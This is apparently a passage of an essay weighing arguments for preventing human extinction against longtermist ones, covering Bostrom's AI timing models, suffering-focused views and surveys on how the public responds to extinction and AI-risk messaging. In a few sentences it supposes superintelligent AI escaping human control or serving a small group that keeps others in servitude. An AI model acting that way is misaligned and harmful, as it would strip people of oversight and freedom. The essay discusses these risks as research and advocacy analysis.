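- **Good civilisations may converge.** Bostrom has suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation would eventually approach the best one. People with vast wealth might run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest on doing good. But they might have mistaken ideas of what is good and build endless temples to a favourite god. Some selfish desires also have no limit. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.
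- **Value may have a ceiling.** Imagine 100 billion happy, free people living in peace on a restored Earth. Hardly anyone would accept a 99.9% chance of extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better. If this world is already close to the highest possible value, many other futures may be too.
- **The best uses of resources may be far better than the rest.** In that case, a civilisation that didn't aim for them would achieve almost nothing by comparison, even if its people thought they were doing well.

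The appeal to a ceiling on value will attract people who already limit value to avoid fanaticism. For them, survival may well be the main thing to secure. But a low ceiling also weakens the argument from future generations, because most possible future people would then add very little value.

*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects all three arguments and gives two further reasons to doubt Dichotomy. First, different groups may divide the universe's resources. If half go to people who use them in the best way and the rest are wasted, the future is about half as good as it could have been. Second, we are uncertain about morality and the facts, so even someone who finds Dichotomy plausible should give some weight to views on which futures can be moderately good.

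The paper therefore recommends some work that a person focused on survival would overlook. Governments could make important treaties expire unless later generations renew them, or ban early claims to resources in space. They could also prevent any one country or company from controlling advanced AI, and slow its development to give people more time to think about what they value. This work matters most if decisions made this century are permanent.

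The hardest part to establish is that the effects of improving institutions would be permanent. Extinction is permanent, but no government has lasted even 10,000 years. The paper argues that advanced AI may make it possible to fix values, institutions and the distribution of power indefinitely, for example under an immortal dictator. If that is wrong, these effects will fade, and preventing extinction is again the more reliable way to help distant generations.

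Someone who counts only people now alive has less reason to care about such decisions, since most people expect to die within a few decades. But under Bostrom's assumption about medicine, a person can hope to live for 1,400 years, and would have to live under whatever government takes power this century. The hope of such a long life makes them impatient for superintelligence, but it should also make them care who controls it.

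### If preventing suffering comes first

Some people think that preventing extreme suffering matters more than saving lives or creating happy ones, so neither survival nor speed is their main concern. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with this view agrees with Bostrom that civilisation is in a bad state, but thinks this makes launching AI even less attractive. He expects that humanity would recover from most catastrophes and that a totalitarian regime without superintelligence would eventually collapse. If so, a long delay would rarely be permanent, and a civilisation too disorganised to launch AI carefully should not launch it at all.

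Another reader points out that Bostrom's models compare ordinary life, a very long life and death, but leave out outcomes worse than death. AI might obey a small group of powerful people who keep everyone else in servitude forever. Medicine that extends good lives could also extend terrible ones, so these outcomes belong in the calculation.

Adding the risk of lasting misery to the simplest model changes the result greatly. Suppose a launch can't cause extinction but has some chance of making everyone miserable for 1,400 years. If a year of misery is as bad as a good year is good, launching improves people's prospects if that chance is below 49%. If a year of misery is ten times as bad, the limit falls to about 9%. (Both figures are new calculations.) Someone who gives suffering this much weight should therefore want a longer delay than is optimal in Bostrom's models, even if they count only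 people now alive.

Giving priority to preventing suffering also changes what to do for future generations. Someone with this priority would find a refuge much less attractive, because the civilisation its survivors rebuilt might contain enormous suffering. They would consider preventing a permanent dictatorship more important than preventing extinction. They could still support much of today's work on AI safety, but they would judge it by whether it makes the worst futures less likely.

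### What each argument recommends

The table assumes the total view in its last column and uses the examples above.

| Decision | Counting only people now alive | Counting future generations |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent an extinction-level disaster in the next few decades | Yes, if it saves lives as cheaply as the alternatives | Yes, even at a much higher cost |
| Delay superintelligence when the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year | About 8 months | About 29 years |
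| Accept a risk of extinction for faster growth | Perhaps, up to a limit that depends on how much extra income is worth | No, if a safer route leads to the same wealth later |
| Cut the risk of nuclear war by 1 point, or of extinction from disease by 0.1 points | Nuclear war | Disease, unless at least one nuclear war in ten would prevent recovery |
| Build a refuge for 1,000 people | No | Yes |
| Create a world government that removes a 1% extinction risk but makes the future 5% worse | Yes, if the harm comes after their lifetimes | No |
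| Keep bad values or rulers from becoming permanent | Mainly if people now alive would suffer under them | Yes, possibly as important as preventing extinction |

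## Which argument persuades people and which institutions use

Either argument can justify most of the work that prevents a disaster, so people who promote that work have to choose which one to present first. The choice depends on the audience, and an argument can persuade people without being sound. If warning listeners about their own families persuaded 90% of them, that would not be evidence of how great the danger is or how much future people matter.

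### How the public judges extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put Parfit's question to 1,251 British adults. They replaced his nuclear war, which kills 99% of people, with an unspecified catastrophe that kills 80%, to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked no catastrophe, the 80% catastrophe and extinction. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and the 80% catastrophe or the one between the 80% catastrophe and extinction. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the second.

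Each participant saw one of five versions of the question. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

| Version | British adults who found extinction uniquely bad | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people infertile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
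| Survivors go on to a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and infertility versions test whether people focus on the victims. When the immediate harm was less upsetting, more British participants noticed the further loss, although the infertility version made no statistically significant difference in the United States. Reminding participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and would have none if everyone died, doubled the share who agreed with Parfit.

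The standard version leaves open whether the survivors recover. Someone who expected the 80% catastrophe to ruin civilisation for good could accept Parfit's reasoning and still choose the first step, so 23% may be too low. The most favourable version changes several things at once. In it, the future has no war, crime or depression, the survivors' descendants are certain to reach that future, and extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. The 77% may therefore have cared about future happiness or about preserving what humanity has already made.

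People seem to agree only weakly with the premise the total view depends on. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 other Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely).

People who work on or support existential risk reduction answer very differently. Of 28 who saw the standard version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may be a key reason why people devote themselves to the cause. People may also form the judgement after joining, since the researchers recruited these participants through an effective altruism newsletter and online groups, where many had probably already seen Parfit's example.

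### Believing in the danger and giving it priority

Alexander and Nanda expect people to care about existential risk once they see that it could kill them. But Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that many people already think extinction fairly likely and still put other things first. In surveys from 2022 to 2024, the median American gave a 5% chance of extinction within a century and the median Chinese participant gave 15%. About three-quarters of each group put it at 1% or more. However, the median American said the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction became society's highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

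The result also depends on whether the question mentions alternatives. In a sample of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. When 251 others ranked it against seven other goals, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, one group began by considering a danger that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This was meant to make the stakes of human extinction more obvious. The median probability of extinction at which people would make preventing it the top priority was 9.5% in this group and 20% in the control group. But the two groups divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five everyday problems in almost the same way.

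In the second experiment, with 568 Americans, one group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a harm by its size. The researchers told this group to use the method in the rest of the survey. The trained participants gave extinction no more priority than untrained participants did, and their median estimate of its probability was lower, at 5% compared with 12%.

Both findings are discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade the public with expected value. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. Alternatively, the training may have made people take unlikely disasters more seriously but also convinced them that this one was less likely, so the two effects cancelled out. Neither experiment tried to show people that the danger was high or that future generations were at stake, so the experiments are weak evidence about how well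 either argument would persuade people in a book or a long conversation.

The public gives some weight to the future. When participants saw a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, the reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die.

### How people react to the word "longtermism"

In his reply to *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, MacAskill cited message tests by Rethink Priorities in which the educated public reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. One of the best-received messages warned that "your children or grandchildren" could well face a disaster. This message falls between the two arguments because it appeals to concern for later generations, but only those the listener may live to know.

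Longtermism did much worse in later tests. Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies in November 2024 under the title *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*. In one, about 2,100 American adults saw the names of several ideas, descriptions of them, or both. Longtermism did badly in all three groups, and people most often chose it as the idea they liked least. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was fairly popular in all three.

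Another of the studies surveyed about 1,200 British adults on how much they liked each idea. They answered on a seven-point scale, according to *Would UK respondents like "effective altruism" or "Global catastrophic risk reduction" more?*, a prediction market that the researchers set up. AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction scored highest, and longtermism scored lowest by a wide margin. Rethink Priorities estimates that about 70% of people would choose effective giving, the next least popular idea, over longtermism.

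The comparison is not quite fair to longtermism. The American study described longtermism as the view that influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away" is a key moral priority, while its description of catastrophic risk reduction listed pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. People may have preferred concrete dangers to an abstract moral claim, whatever they thought of future generations. They also may not act on an idea they like. Rethink Priorities itself warns against relying too much on pilot studies and says that a different longtermist message might do better.

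MacAskill had warned that it is easy to guess wrong about which ideas will catch on, and the pilots support his warning. Before the results came out, people bet on six of them in prediction markets. Four of the six forecasts were wrong, including the forecast that the British would like effective altruism more than global catastrophic risk reduction.

### Messages about AI

The probability argument also has trouble with the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents repeatedly saw sets of four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Jobs scored highest on average, children also did well,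 and existential risk came last. Existential risk did best among people aged 18 to 24, but it ranked only fourth even in that group.

Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. If they are right about reminders of death, "you and everyone you know might die" is a poor opening line, because making the danger personal drives people away. They acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion, seems to be an exception. But its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

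Their test ranks messages against each other, so the message in last place could still have persuaded some people. It also measures what respondents thought would persuade them, not what they did. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes from its own surveys that June. It would be useful for someone who isn't planning a campaign to repeat the test.

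Short explanations of the danger may persuade people better than slogans. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 Americans each read one of four texts: a report of experts' fears, an explanation of how AI could pursue its goals too literally, an analogy explaining superintelligence, or a story about gradual loss of control. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned. But the study had no control group, 20 of the readers were Wilson's friends and family, and people who have just read a warning may feel they ought to report more concern. The differences between the texts weren't statistically significant.

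None of these studies gave one group the probability argument and another the stakes argument, and then measured who donated, volunteered or changed careers. The best evidence is that most people don't think about the future that extinction would prevent unless prompted, dislike the name "longtermism", and respond more readily to familiar harms than to extinction. This somewhat supports leading with the danger to people alive today, but less than Alexander and Nanda might hope.

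### Which argument to lead with

Alexander gives three reasons for talking about existential risk instead of longtermism. Existential risk is a compelling problem even without controversial assumptions, focusing on it avoids the charge of neglecting people who are suffering now, and it directs objections to the most important question, whether we are likely to die soon. Nanda adds that every extra claim in a strange argument is another chance to lose the listener. He would introduce moral philosophy later, to people who already accept that the risks are high.

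MacAskill prefers to promote goals over the means of reaching them, because the best means can change. He gives two examples of campaigns that went wrong:

- People who give up meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to supply the same amount of meat.
- Environmentalists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s left their movement hostile to one of the best sources of clean energy.

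He therefore thinks people who join only out of fear of AI might later leave the cause or even try to speed up AI development. He also worries that they would overlook other threats to the long-term future, such as AI that stays under control but makes bad values permanent. If near-term risk turned out to be low, the people who had warned about it would lose credibility.

These are good reasons to tell recruits about the underlying goal, but nobody has shown that people who join for the sake of future generations stay longer. They might lose interest in preventing extinction if, for example, they come to agree with Thorstad that the risk will stay high for many centuries. And as one reader replied to MacAskill, anyone who is going to work on AI risk has to be convinced that the risk is real anyway, so starting with longtermism only adds a step.

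Campaigns built on everyday harms face a more severe form of MacAskill's problem. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that worry about jobs and children will create demand for policies that also reduce catastrophic risks. But a voter worried about unemployment might be satisfied with retraining schemes, and a parent might be satisfied with age limits on chatbots. Neither policy would do much to prevent a superintelligent system from escaping human control.

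By Lifland's own estimates, preventing extinction isn't clearly better than other ways of helping people now alive, so he would find it intellectually dishonest, "to some extent", to tell people that the danger to present lives is enough to make it their priority. He minds less if the speaker makes clear that much of the motive is that extinction would be worse than the deaths alone. He thinks this honesty matters most with people who might devote their careers to the problem, somewhat less with donors, and perhaps less still with policymakers.

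Whether the short pitch is misleading depends on what it claims. A longtermist who thinks AI could kill everyone within 20 years can honestly say so without mentioning future generations. But telling a donor that AI safety is the best way to save present lives would be misleading if the speaker believes bednets may save them just as cheaply. Nanda can make the first claim and also defend a career in AI safety without mentioning future generations, because his reasons mainly concern people alive today.

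By 2022, critics were accusing the movement of managing its image. A Salon article that year warned readers to be "very cautious" about how MacAskill and his colleagues present their views. MacAskill has said openly that he promotes the weaker form of longtermism partly because he thinks it usually leads to the same actions as the strong form. This is a reasonable way to build agreement, but such critics might find it suspicious, and it can easily lead listeners to underestimate how much some longtermists would give up for future generations. Shulman and Thornley ask longtermists to accept democratic limits in private as well as in public, which would address the same suspicion.

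In response to Lifland, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours proposed a compromise in which speakers open with the possibility of a catastrophe soon, because it is the most important message and probably the best received, and mention future generations a few steps later as a further reason. Lifland recommends much the same order. He would also compare concern for future people with concern about climate change, which many listeners already share.

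### The reasons organisations give

Some funders have publicly appealed to the value of the future. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund said it aimed to support projects to "improve humanity's long-term prospects", a phrase that doesn't depend on a catastrophe being likely. Alexander quotes the line as an example of how common such branding had become.

Karnofsky (2014) discussed a similar idea on the blog of GiveWell, whose project for larger grants later became the foundation Open Philanthropy. He described a popular view among effective altruists that most of the people we can help "haven't been born yet". On that view, we can help them by lowering catastrophic risks, speeding up economic growth and improving technology. This argument also depends mainly on the number of future people, not the probability of a disaster.

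Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving 2025). It said that its mission was unchanged and that it wanted to help more funders increase their impact. It was turning its former focus areas into funds, and according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a "Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund" will support work on those risks. The fund's name is compatible with both arguments. It contains the phrase that did well in Rethink Priorities' tests, but that is no evidence of why the foundation chose it.

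The best-known public statement on AI risk is also neutral between the two arguments. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It gives no probability and doesn't mention future generations. It compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which most people already fear because of the danger to themselves, but a signatory could equally have been thinking of the 10^16 people who might never live.

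Such broad wording makes agreement easier. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the sentence in July 2023, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. But agreeing with it only means accepting that preventing extinction from AI is "a global priority" among others. The surveys by Coleman and colleagues show that many people who accept that would still put health care and schools first.

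Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the high-probability argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They predict that if anyone creates superintelligent AI, it will kill everyone now alive. If they are right, even someone who gave no weight to future generations would have strong reason to care.

Soares presented this case at Harvard in March 2026, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, raised counterarguments. They surveyed the audience before and after. The 89 people who answered both times estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the share who strongly agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence rose from 73% to 85%.

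These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The largest changes came from people who knew little about the subject. Nine of those 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found the counterarguments more convincing, though two people are too few to tell. An hour of argument can evidently change an interested audience's estimate of how likely extinction is, but the researchers didn't ask what people would give up to prevent it.
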